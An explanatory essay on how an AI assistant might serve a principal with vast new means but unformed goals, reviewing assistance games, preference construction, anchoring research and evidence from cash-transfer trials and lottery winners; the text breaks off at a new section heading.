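# How an AI assistant should act when its principal gains vast options and has no settled goals

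## The problem of a principal who does not yet know what to want

An AI assistant acts on behalf of a person or group, called its principal. Designers usually give it the task of finding out what the principal wants and then helping to bring it about. This assumes that the principal wants something in particular, which may not be true when a person's means grow very suddenly. Her old goals suited the narrow limits she used to live within, and she has not yet formed new ones.

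Mara, an invented hospital administrator, has three goals: to pay off her house, drop her night shifts and see her sister more often. One morning she gains control of a fund of ten billion dollars, along with an assistant able to carry out almost any lawful project. By evening her $300,000 mortgage is paid off with 0.003 percent of the fund, a colleague has taken over the night shifts, and her sister has agreed to come every other weekend. The assistant asks what she would like next, and she does not know.

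A goal is a state of affairs that someone is trying to bring about, such as a house without a mortgage. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, as when Mara prefers day shifts to night shifts. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and machine learning researchers use it to represent what someone wants. A reward function for Mara's old life might give ten points for a cleared mortgage, two for each weekend with her sister and minus one for each night shift. A program could then compare any two plans for her month by adding up the points. Mara could not assign points in this way to the things she might do with the ten billion dollars.

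The word "principal" comes from economics, where an employer (the principal) tries to set incentives so that an employee (the agent), who has other desires, serves the employer's ends. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that with machines the problem comes entirely from a difference in information, since anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. Mara and her assistant don't have this difference, because neither of them knows the correct reward function.

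### The standard picture

Most methods for fitting an AI system to a person's wishes estimate a reward function from evidence and then act on the estimate. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does, assumes that the behaviour is a fairly good way of getting what she wants, and works backwards to the reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and training then adjusts the assistant to score well on it. Both methods commonly assume that the probability of a choice c follows the rule

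P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where U is the person's utility function (a numerical measure of how much she prefers each outcome), E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from c, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If Mara takes a day shift over a night shift nine times out of ten, the rule puts the difference in utility between them at ln 9, or about 2.2, in units of 1/β.

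Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the outlook behind such methods "preferentist" and find four assumptions in it:

- People act, more or less, so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
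- An assistant with one principal should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An assistant with several principals should maximise the satisfaction of their preferences added together.

Few researchers defend all four as a single theory, but most approaches rely on at least two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using reward functions for assistants that work across the whole of someone's life. They do not object to them for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people trade cost against quality without much difficulty and a learned reward function can serve well enough.

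A more cautious version of the standard picture keeps the assistant uncertain about what its principal wants. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell bases this version on three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it does not know at the start what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Formally, this is an assistance game. A value θ, drawn at random at the start, determines what the human wants. Only the human sees θ. The two then act in turn or together, and both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world, each player's action and θ. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of these rewards over time. Because the reward is shared, the machine benefits from learning θ and the human benefits from teaching it.

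Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the teaching with an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two paperclips, and a robot that began with no leaning either way infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1. It then makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 of value on her own turn to signal her preference to the robot, which she can do because she knows θ.

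Researchers have since made such games much larger. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible houses. The assistant watches the builder mark out a foundation and digs the rest. When the builder knocks one block off a wall that is too high, the assistant lowers the whole wall. A simulated builder working alone finished about 71 percent of the house in 200 actions. With the assistant, the builder finished about 80 percent in 158 actions. In every game, the builder could see the plan. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also lets the human, and only the human, see the objective.

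Russell lists an extension for humans who do not know their own preferences, and he counts the plasticity of preferences among the important open problems. In the magazine interview *ai and uncertainty*, he said, "We are not born with fixed reward functions." But the extension, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, still assumes that the human has a true set of preferences, which the human and the machine discover together.

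### Four reasons an assistant may not know what to do

An assistant that lacks a clear instruction may be facing any of four conditions, and from outside they can look alike.

**The goal is unknown to the assistant.** Mara wants her house repainted in the green it had when she bought it, but has not said so. The assistant can learn this from data, as the standard picture assumes. A question, an old photograph or a complaint after the first coat would be enough. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that learns goals by asking, built from a large language model (a program trained on text that can hold a conversation). Before asking a question, it simulates the answers that users with different intents would give and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks only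 if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. On household tasks it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, against 44 percent for a system specially trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The users were also language models, and the researchers had written each one's intent into its instructions.

**Goals conflict.** Mara wants to keep the fund secret so that her friends will treat her as before. She also wants to hide nothing from her sister, who has never kept a secret. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and the layers can conflict. More data might show that a conflict is only apparent (perhaps the sister has become discreet). If the conflict is real, more data only help the assistant understand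 both sides better. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that even when an AI system has learned all of a person's partial preferences and the process that combines them, it is often unclear what should happen next. Mara's past choices show which side won before, but that is weak evidence about which should win now. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, holds that for some values no correct weights exist.

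**Some options have no ranking.** Suppose Mara settles on health care and two projects remain, a children's hospital in her own city and forty clinics in a poor rural region. She has visited both sites and read every estimate, and she ranks neither above the other. She doesn't consider them equal either. If she did, any improvement to one would make her prefer it, but when the planners add ten beds to the hospital at no extra cost, she still doesn't prefer the hospital. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies this "small improvement test" to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Perfect forecasts of both outcomes would have left his choice just as hard. A minority of philosophers disagree and think such choices are hard only because the chooser is ignorant of something. If they are right, this condition is a case of missing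 information.

A reward function cannot represent a principal's inability to compare two options, because a single score either ranks them or makes them equal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data generally have to pick one of the two options, so the data also fails to record when they cannot compare them. A questionnaire that allowed this answer would show the assistant where the principal's preferences are missing, but it would not supply them.

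**The goal has not formed.** Mara has no answer, even a hidden one, to what the fund should be for over the next thirty years. She is not indifferent, since she would turn down some proposals at once, but she has not developed standards for choosing among the rest. With the hospital and the clinics, she had standards, but they did not settle the choice. The boundary between the two cases is not sharp. Wang holds that people who start with no preference can form one by deliberating, without learning any new fact, and someone halfway through doing so also has an unformed goal.

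Designers of ordinary software face a small version of this problem. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran et al., 2026) reviews 198 papers on AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. It distinguishes "underexpressed" details, where the user has a specific answer in mind, from "indeterminate" ones, where the user forms an answer only during the interaction. "Underconstrained" details cause less trouble, since any reasonable choice will satisfy the user. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a personal essay in a "unique tone" but cannot say which tone until they have rejected one draft as too emotional and another as too distant.

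Kim and colleagues also measured what happens when an assistant asks such people questions. When they instructed the language model Llama to help users discover their intents, it mostly asked clarifying questions, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6 to 40.0 percent. Another model, Qwen, followed the same instruction by offering concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0 percent. The researchers had programmed the simulated users to be unable to state an intent they had not yet discovered, so the fall in Llama's score illustrates the problem more than it proves that people have it. The simulated users also had a complete tree of intents from the start, which a suitable draft or suggestion could help them discover. Kim and colleagues concede that real users may start with no direction and form their intents entirely through the interaction.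 Mara is closer to this case, in which the assistant has more influence over the result.

An assistant built on the standard picture would have trouble noticing that Mara has no settled goal. It holds a probability for each possible θ, and after every remark it multiplies that probability by the chance that a person with that θ would have made the remark. If Mara, pressed for an answer, says "a hospital, I suppose", the assistant raises the probability that she wants a hospital. A dozen such answers could leave it nearly certain of a goal she never had, and experiments on constructed preferences suggest that asking a question can itself produce the answer. A designer could allow for her hesitation by setting β low, which would make the assistant's belief narrow more slowly, but the assistant would still be estimating a utility function that does not exist.

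### Where preferences come from

A thoughtful adult with years of decisions behind her can still lack a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is because people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons, a process they propose to model in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several distinct standards, such as fairness or beauty. She then weighs these evaluations as far as the context allows, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides.

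Mara can evaluate a malaria programme by the lives it would save, its fairness, and what it would mean to people she knows. At the hospital she also had settled ways of weighing one consideration against another, such as overtime pay against waiting times. She has none for spending on the scale of a health ministry, so the middle stage yields no ranking and the assistant has no preference to match.

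The same account distinguishes two ways a preference can change. Mara may learn that a vaccine works better than she thought. Her new preference is then better informed than the old one, and an assistant could reasonably have aimed at it from the beginning. Or she may take up a new way of life, or her preferences may merely drift. Her later preference is then no more informed or rational than the earlier one. Formal models that let θ change over time immediately encounter this second kind of change.

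Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant and treat the principal's preferences as evidence about how to meet it. A good assistant does not presume to know what the person values, admits that some choices are hard, and lets her values grow without manipulating them. The paper offers this as a research agenda and leaves society to settle what the ideal requires. In Mara's case, the ideal gives clearer guidance on how the assistant should behave than on what it should do next, even though the ten billion dollars has to be held somewhere overnight.

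### Groups, governments and the first evening

The principal may also be a family, a company or a state. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, expects that machines may help governments decide on taxes, health care and war, much as they may help individuals decide on careers and marriage. A small country that discovers gas could be in Mara's position. On the standard picture, its assistant would maximise a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities, U = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ, which requires a utility function for each citizen. If the citizens have not yet formed views about the new options, the assistant cannot calculate this sum. A referendum would still produce a result, just as Mara would give an answer if asked.

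On the first evening, Mara says she might like to build a hospital in the town where she was born. Nearly all the systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed would act on the remark, because they do not distinguish a tentative wish from a firm commitment. Mara's assistant could do the same and have architects at work by morning. It could instead wait, keeping the fund safe and uncommitted until she is surer. It could extrapolate, working out what she would want if she knew more and had reflected longer, and act on that. Or it could help her think by setting out possibilities and questions and leaving the answer to her. It could also combine these approaches, for example by surveying the land for the hospital while she makes up her mind.

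## How people form preferences they do not yet have

When Mara says she might like to build a hospital, she may be reporting a wish she has had for years, or one she formed because the assistant asked. Psychologists call it preference construction when people form a preference while choosing or being asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the experiments that led to this idea. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits it when people choose among complex and unfamiliar things, such as careers, homes or surgical treatments. They have no complete ranking to consult, so they build one from whatever the question brings to mind.

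### Two bets and two rankings

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of the best-known of these experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Players considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The P bet (P for probability) gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24.
- The $ bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5.

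The P bet offers an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The $ bet offers a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both pay 9 chips on average. Each player first chose which bet to play and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88 percent put a higher price on the $ bet. Even among those who had chosen the P bet, 87 percent priced the $ bet higher.

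Suppose a player chooses the P bet over the $ bet, then asks 8 chips for the P bet and 12 for the $ bet. If her prices match what the bets are worth to her, she should prefer the $ bet, because she would rather have 12 chips than 8. Theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking will produce the same ranking, a principle called procedure invariance. Her answers violate it because her choice and her prices rank the bets in opposite orders.

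Such a player can also lose money without playing either bet. If she will buy and sell at her own prices, someone can sell her the $ bet for 12 chips, let her swap it for the P bet, and buy that back for 8. She ends up 4 chips poorer and has no bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people kept to their answers even when this happened to them repeatedly.

The reversal could also happen if the player's preferences ran in a circle, with the P bet above the $ bet, the $ bet above some sum of money, and that sum above the P bet. To test this, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash that lay between the prices they had set for the two bets. Only 10 percent of the reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90 percent violated procedure invariance, mostly because people had priced the $ bet so high that, in a straight choice, they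 would have taken that sum over the bet. Slovic's explanation is that being asked for a price draws people's attention to the amounts of money in the bet, so they start from the 79 chips and adjust downwards, but not far enough. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments and designed their own to remove them, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same trades repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Mara will not get that kind of practice with a ten-billion-dollar fund.

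A reversal closer to Mara's decisions involves road safety. Given two programmes, 67 percent of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in so that the programmes became equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. If Mara's assistant asks which of two malaria programmes she prefers, she may well pick the one that saves more people. If it asks how many dollars the extra lives are worth, her answer may favour the cheaper one.

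### Arbitrary first values and orderly later ones

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found that the values people construct can look quite orderly even when their starting point is arbitrary. The researchers showed 55 business students six products worth about $70 on average, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number (a US government identification number) and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. They then stated the most they would pay for each. The purchases could be real, and the rules made it best to answer honestly.

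Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. The digits acted as an anchor, a number that comes up before a judgement and pulls the judgement towards itself. Yet the students seemed to know which items were worth more, even though they didn't know how much any item was worth. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

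Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a shopper's range is $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle and $10 to $50 for a rare one. Her range does not settle whether to buy the ordinary bottle at $25, but she has to answer, and she says yes. She then uses that answer as a precedent and reasons that if the ordinary bottle is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more. Her later answers will be consistent with each other, so an observer could easily conclude that she had known her values all along.

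The students might have been unsure what a keyboard sells for, so for most of their other experiments the researchers used something with no market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. In one experiment, 132 participants heard it for 30 seconds. One group then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, a second group said whether they would for 50 cents, and a third group got no such question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for further sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. On average, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents, the group that got no question asked for 44, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. All three groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the gap between them had not closed after nine rounds.

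Order also affected the prices people set. In a version with sounds ten times as long, some people priced them from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest. The 300-second sound came second in both orders, but people who started with the shortest sound asked $5.56 for it, while those who started with the longest asked $3.65. If Mara reacted the same way, she would set a bigger budget for the middle item on a list that ran from a small clinic up to a large hospital than on the same list in reverse.

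Another experiment tested whether later suggestions cancel the first. Forty-four students heard three different unpleasant sounds, each with its own suggested payment. For half of them, the suggestions were 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and for the other half the order was reversed. For the third sound, the students who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started with 90 asked for 63. The first suggestion still had more influence than the latest one, although it had been for a different sound.

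Bidding against other people did not remove the anchor's effect. In auctions of six to eight people who could see one another's bids, the bids within each group converged, but groups that started with a low anchor paid an average of 8 cents per sound, while those that started with a high anchor paid 59 cents. A family or board that agrees on a figure might take the agreement as a sign that the figure is right, even though everyone started from the same suggestion.

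### Good or bad?

The people in the headphones at least agreed that the noise was unpleasant. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked whether people always know if an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom has to whitewash a fence and gets his friends to pay for a turn by acting as if it were a treat. The researchers offered students a poetry reading in which Ariely, their professor, would read Walt Whitman. They asked 75 students whether they would pay $2 to attend and 71 others whether they would attend if paid $2. They then told all the students that the reading would be free. Of those first asked about paying, 35 percent wanted to come, compared with 8 percent of those first asked about being paid.

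The first question might have given the students a hint about the quality of the reading, so in a later version Ariely read aloud for a minute first. The students could also see that the last digit of their social security number decided which question they answered. The gap remained: 49 percent of one group and 9 percent of the other were willing to attend for free. In a further experiment, students named larger sums for longer readings, whether they were paying or being paid.

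In the version with the sample, both groups would on average have needed payment to attend, $1.13 in one and $4.46 in the other. The students therefore shared some sense that the reading was a chore, and the question changed the minds of a large minority. The researchers had also deliberately picked an ambiguous experience, but much of what Mara could do with her fund is similarly ambiguous. Asking how much someone would have to pay her to chair a foundation presents the job as a burden, while asking how much of her time she would give to chair one presents it as an opportunity. She has never done the job, so she has little basis for rejecting either description.

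### How much of the effect survives

Later attempts to repeat the anchoring experiments had mixed results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis again used ordinary goods, with computer-generated random numbers as anchors. In the original experiment, the correlation between anchor and price ranged from about 0.32 to 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fudenberg and colleagues found correlations between −0.11 and 0.21 for the lowest price people would sell at (willingness to accept, or WTA) and close to zero for the highest price they would pay (willingness to pay, or WTP). They found no anchoring with simple lotteries.

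Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first headphone experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The high anchor raised prices by 29 percent, about half as much as in the original, and the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.25). They could not compare the two sets of answers in detail because the original data were lost. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, objected that the experiment was too imprecise to count as a failed replication. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so they had little room to fall, and the results were compatible with no effect or with a larger percentage effect than in the original. Maniadis and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from their experiment alone.

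In the most useful of the replications, *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) tried to explain the disagreement by varying the source of the anchor, how they recruited people and what story they told them. None of these made a clear difference, and anchoring appeared throughout. In their first experiment, with 116 students, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average price by 19 cents. People with anchors in the top fifth offered 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in the original. Across studies, they also found that anchors have more effect when they fall within the range of prices people find plausible.

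Reviews that pool many experiments support a real effect with important limits. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect on average. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers numerical judgements of every kind, with 2,601 results. Groups with high anchors ended up about 0.8 standard deviations above groups with low ones, which is a large difference. But the effect was smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake. The evidence on money is less consistent than that on randomness, since Li and colleagues found no clear influence of incentives. Nor did a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the larger review. (In a preregistered experiment, researchers commit to their analysis before they collect data.)

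A figure that seems plausible and possibly relevant tends to pull people's own figures some way towards it. This finding has held up better as a general rule than the claim that a meaningless number can triple what someone will pay for a keyboard. Mara would have good reason to consider her assistant's figures relevant, so the weak results with random numbers offer her limited reassurance.

### Preferences that wait for experience

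The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues that research on preference construction has made preferences look more malleable than they are. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he proposes that people also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things, even things they have never encountered. Such a disposition can stay inactive until the person comes across the right object, and it does not depend on how a question is worded. Experiments on construction usually measure preferences at the moment of choice, when people have little to go on, so they reveal less about what people will enjoy after living with something for a while. If Mara spends an afternoon teaching trainee nurses and discovers that she loves it, her enjoyment seems to come from a disposition she already had rather than from how the organisers set up the afternoon.

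Some of the anchoring results fit this view. After the long headphone experiment, Ariely and colleagues had people rank the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding spoiled milk. The anchor had changed the prices by more than two dollars, but it had no detectable effect on the ranking. In another experiment, it did not significantly change how many people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise. People may have had a fairly stable dislike of the noise but no stable way of putting a price on it. But anchors can also affect trade-offs that do not involve money. When people had to choose between the noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade, those who had first considered one minute of noise would tolerate up to 82 seconds of it, on average, to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would tolerate up to 162 seconds.

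Inherent preferences limit how far an assistant's questions can shape what will make a person happy. If Mara has a lasting dislike of public attention, clever wording might get her to agree to become the face of a foundation, but it won't make her happy in the role. These preferences are usually too general to determine a budget, though. Her love of teaching nurses would be a reason to fund a nursing school, but it wouldn't settle whether the school should have two hundred students or twenty thousand.

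### Liking what one has chosen

Making a choice can also change what people prefer afterward. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to keep, and rate them all again. The second time, they rated the chosen appliance higher and the rejected one lower. Researchers call this choice-induced preference change, and the traditional explanation is that people feel uneasy about what they gave up and persuade themselves that they chose well.

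For decades, such experiments had a flaw, which Chen and Risen described in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). Ratings are noisy, so a woman who has always slightly preferred the toaster may happen to give the toaster and the iron the same score. She then picks the toaster and rates it higher the next time, although her preference never changed. Later experiments correct for this, for example by comparing people who make their choice between two rounds of rating with people who choose after both rounds. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments with such corrections in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021) and found that choosing still changed preferences.

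Choosing seems to change people's preferences most when they were unsure to begin with. In *Choosing What We Like vs Liking What We Choose*, Lee and Daunizeau (2020) had people rate snack foods and state how certain they were of each rating, then choose between foods they had rated about equally. The ratings moved further apart when people had been less certain of them. Lee and Daunizeau think most of the change happens during a hard decision, as people work out what the options are worth to them. If so, some of the change comes from useful thinking rather than from justifying the choice afterwards.

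When first asked, 55 percent of students in the three-sound experiment would listen for 10 cents and 73 percent for 90 cents, a gap that could be due to chance. By the third sound, the figures were 41 and 82 percent. After only two rounds of naming prices, the students had become much more sensitive to the amount offered, as if they now had a price in mind.

### The first figure Mara hears

Suppose the assistant responds to Mara's remark about a hospital by saying, "A hospital like that might cost $400 million." It could as easily have chosen a $100 million hospital as its example. If the amount she was willing to spend rose by 19 cents for every extra dollar in the example, as prices did in the first experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the larger example would add $57 million. Nobody has measured anchoring at this scale, so the calculation only shows that even the smaller effect from the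 replications could matter a great deal.

Mara's later answers might then not reveal the first example's influence. She would offer more for 500 beds than for 300, and more for a teaching hospital than for a plain one. A program that fitted a reward function to these answers could fit them well and predict her next one, but it would still have learned a scale that the first example helped to set. An assistant that treats consistency as evidence of a settled goal could therefore be misled. One test of whether Mara's figure is her own is whether she would have given a similar one after a different opening, but the assistant cannot observe that in a single conversation.

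The evidence best supports this inference for amounts of the same kind, such as the budgets of successive hospitals. The evidence is weaker for choices between a hospital and something very different, because the price anchors had no detectable effect on how people compared the noise with other annoyances. A first plan could still gain an advantage in other ways. If Mara approves a land survey for the hospital, for example, she may come to like the hospital more because she has made that choice.

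There is reason to expect a weaker effect on Mara than on the people in the laboratory. Most of the experiments took less than half an hour, and none gave participants a week to reconsider. Mara can take her time over a figure, hire an economist and compare it with what other hospitals cost. She also has far more reason to be careful than someone pricing a bottle of wine. None of these experiments followed people for months, so they do not establish whether a first figure would still influence her after so much scrutiny.

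Other differences suggest that anchors could affect Mara more. *50 Years of Anchoring* found that people who knew more about a subject were less affected, and *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2017) found larger anchoring effects in the wage demands of people with less education and work experience. Mara knows what an extra night shift is worth but has never had to put a value on a hospital. Her range of acceptable answers may run from fifty million dollars to several billion, so an anchor could change her answer a great deal. A windfall may also unsettle people's goals in ways that buying a keyboard does not unsettle a student's. Experiments with AI systems already provide more direct evidence of influence on what users want.

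Some of the assistant's influence would be reasonable. If $400 million is a careful estimate of what a good hospital costs, Mara ought to move towards it. Figures that the assistant picked only as illustrations are a problem, because she can't easily tell them from estimates. Doctors face a similar problem. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic cites, argues that a doctor who informs a patient and describes the options is already helping to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. Mara's assistant can't avoid the problem by keeping quiet about costs, because she would then take her first figure from a newspaper or a friend.

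## What happens to goals when constraints are removed

By the end of her first day with the fund, Mara has paid off her mortgage and quit her night shifts. She had wanted to do both to escape a limit, and now that the limit is gone, both goals are complete. She will still want to see her sister next month, because she wants that for its own sake. Money has also helped less with this goal, since each of them has only so many free weekends.

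Philosophers call a goal instrumental if someone wants it for the sake of something else, and final if she wants it for itself. A person short of money or time has plenty of instrumental goals and may go years without asking what they are for. The assistant could ask Mara why she wanted the house paid off, and she would probably say she wanted to feel secure. If it then asked what she had hoped to do once she felt secure, she might remember an old plan or realise she never had one.

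### Wanting what seemed possible

Limits also affect which goals people form. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when someone stops wanting a thing because she cannot have it, through a process she neither chooses nor notices. He contrasts this with deliberately learning to be content with what one can get, as the Stoics advised. He also describes the opposite tendency, wanting something mainly because it is out of reach.

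Mara used to say that she had no interest in running anything bigger than her department. She may have a lasting dislike of authority, or she may have lost interest because nobody was going to offer her anything bigger. Elster suggests looking at what happens when circumstances change and then change back. A preference that has adapted to the available options tends to reverse each time, while one that comes from experience of both options usually does not. Mara's remark is weak evidence about what she would want now. It would be much stronger if she had once run a large organisation and hated it.

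### A thousand dollars a month

A trial in Illinois and Texas gives some idea of how goals change when money problems ease. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month from 2020 to 2023, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month for comparison. The participants were 21 to 40 years old, with household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty level.

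OpenResearch's *Dream bigger. Do more. Consider more* (2024) reports that, at the start, unmet needs, unstable housing and bad jobs had left some participants unable to form goals at all. They had lacked the time and energy to think ahead, which is not quite what Elster describes, since they had not talked themselves out of anything. Others had hopes, often close to the life they already knew. In OpenResearch's *The American Dream*, a single mother called Abbie pictures herself in a house with a partner and her children, working as a supervisor. An interview cannot show whether she adapted her hopes to what seemed realistic or would choose exactly this life with any amount of money.

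The money had a clearer effect on people's plans than on their actions. By the end, recipients were 6 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to plan further education. By the third year, they were 5 points more likely to have an idea for a business. On average they were not significantly more likely to have started one, although Black and female recipients were. Recipients were also 3.3 points more likely to have taken up education or training in the final year. OpenResearch is cautious about that last figure because most of its estimates for education lose statistical significance after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

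Recipients spent the money largely on food, rent and transport. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 38 to 50 cents of each extra dollar went on services and goods that people use up quickly, and another 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting goods. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues) found little change in how household members divided decisions and work. Recipients reported greater well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the difference then disappeared.

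Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients also worked 1.3 hours less per week and that their income apart from the payments fell by about $2,000 a year. Yet in OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, recipients scored 2 percent higher than the comparison group on an index of how much people value work in itself. Interviews suggested that the money let them hold out for jobs that suited them or spend more time with their children. If Mara cut back at the hospital, an assistant that inferred her values from her hours could wrongly conclude that she cared less about work.

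Corinth and Mayhew (2026), who reviewed American trials of guaranteed income, warn that even the best trials took place during or soon after the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the results may not carry over to a permanent programme. The recipients in Illinois and Texas knew that their payments would stop after three years and total $36,000, so they had good reason not to make major life changes that depended on the money.

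### Lottery winners

Lottery prizes are larger, and the winners can keep them. Winners may differ from other people, though, because those who buy more tickets win more often. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues dealt with this in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* by comparing Swedish players who had the same chance of winning a given amount. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets. Their data covered about 200,000 people of working age. Nearly 1,500 of the prizes were worth more than a million kronor (about $140,000), or roughly six times a typical Swede's disposable income in 2000.

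For each million kronor won, yearly earnings fell by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 percent of the average. Winners worked 1.3 hours less per week, the same reduction as in the American trial, though for a much larger sum. Earnings fell almost immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years. Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that winners changed employer, occupation, industry or place of work. Income from self-employment fell too, so winners do not seem to have been waiting for the money to start a business.

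Tax records show what people did, which is only indirect evidence of what they wanted. In *Pocketbook Politics*, Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024) used a survey of 3,362 lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draws. They found no evidence that winning had changed people's moral values, which they measured by asking how defensible various behaviours were. Winners also did not become more convinced that success comes from hard work. They became more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, but only by 0.044 standard deviations for each $100,000 won. Brännlund and colleagues also describe earlier findings that winners spread their spending over decades and remained more satisfied with their finances over ten years later.

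Larsson (2011), in *Becoming a Winner but Staying the Same*, surveyed 420 Swedish lottery winners whose prizes ranged from about $67,000 to $1 million. Most tried to avoid the transformation that people often imagine when they fantasise about winning, which an earlier study of letters to a Finnish newspaper described as becoming someone else, somewhere else. About 98 percent said they had been concerned to stay themselves, and three-quarters wanted to work however much money they had. Only 17 percent had bought a new home, though many had redecorated and half travelled more. Over half said time with family and friends mattered most in their lives, while fewer than a tenth named personal growth.

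Larsson thinks a large prize threatens people's sense of who they are, their routines and their place among friends, so they hold on to all three. Their spending fits this explanation. Winners who were paid all at once were more likely to save or invest the money, while those paid in monthly instalments were more likely to spend it on leisure, perhaps because a monthly sum felt less disruptive. But the survey had no comparison group, and people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that money has changed them.

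Together, these studies suggest that most people who receive a windfall keep the aims they had. They work a little less and live a little more comfortably, and some start to plan for things they had ruled out, such as a degree.

### From one million to ten billion

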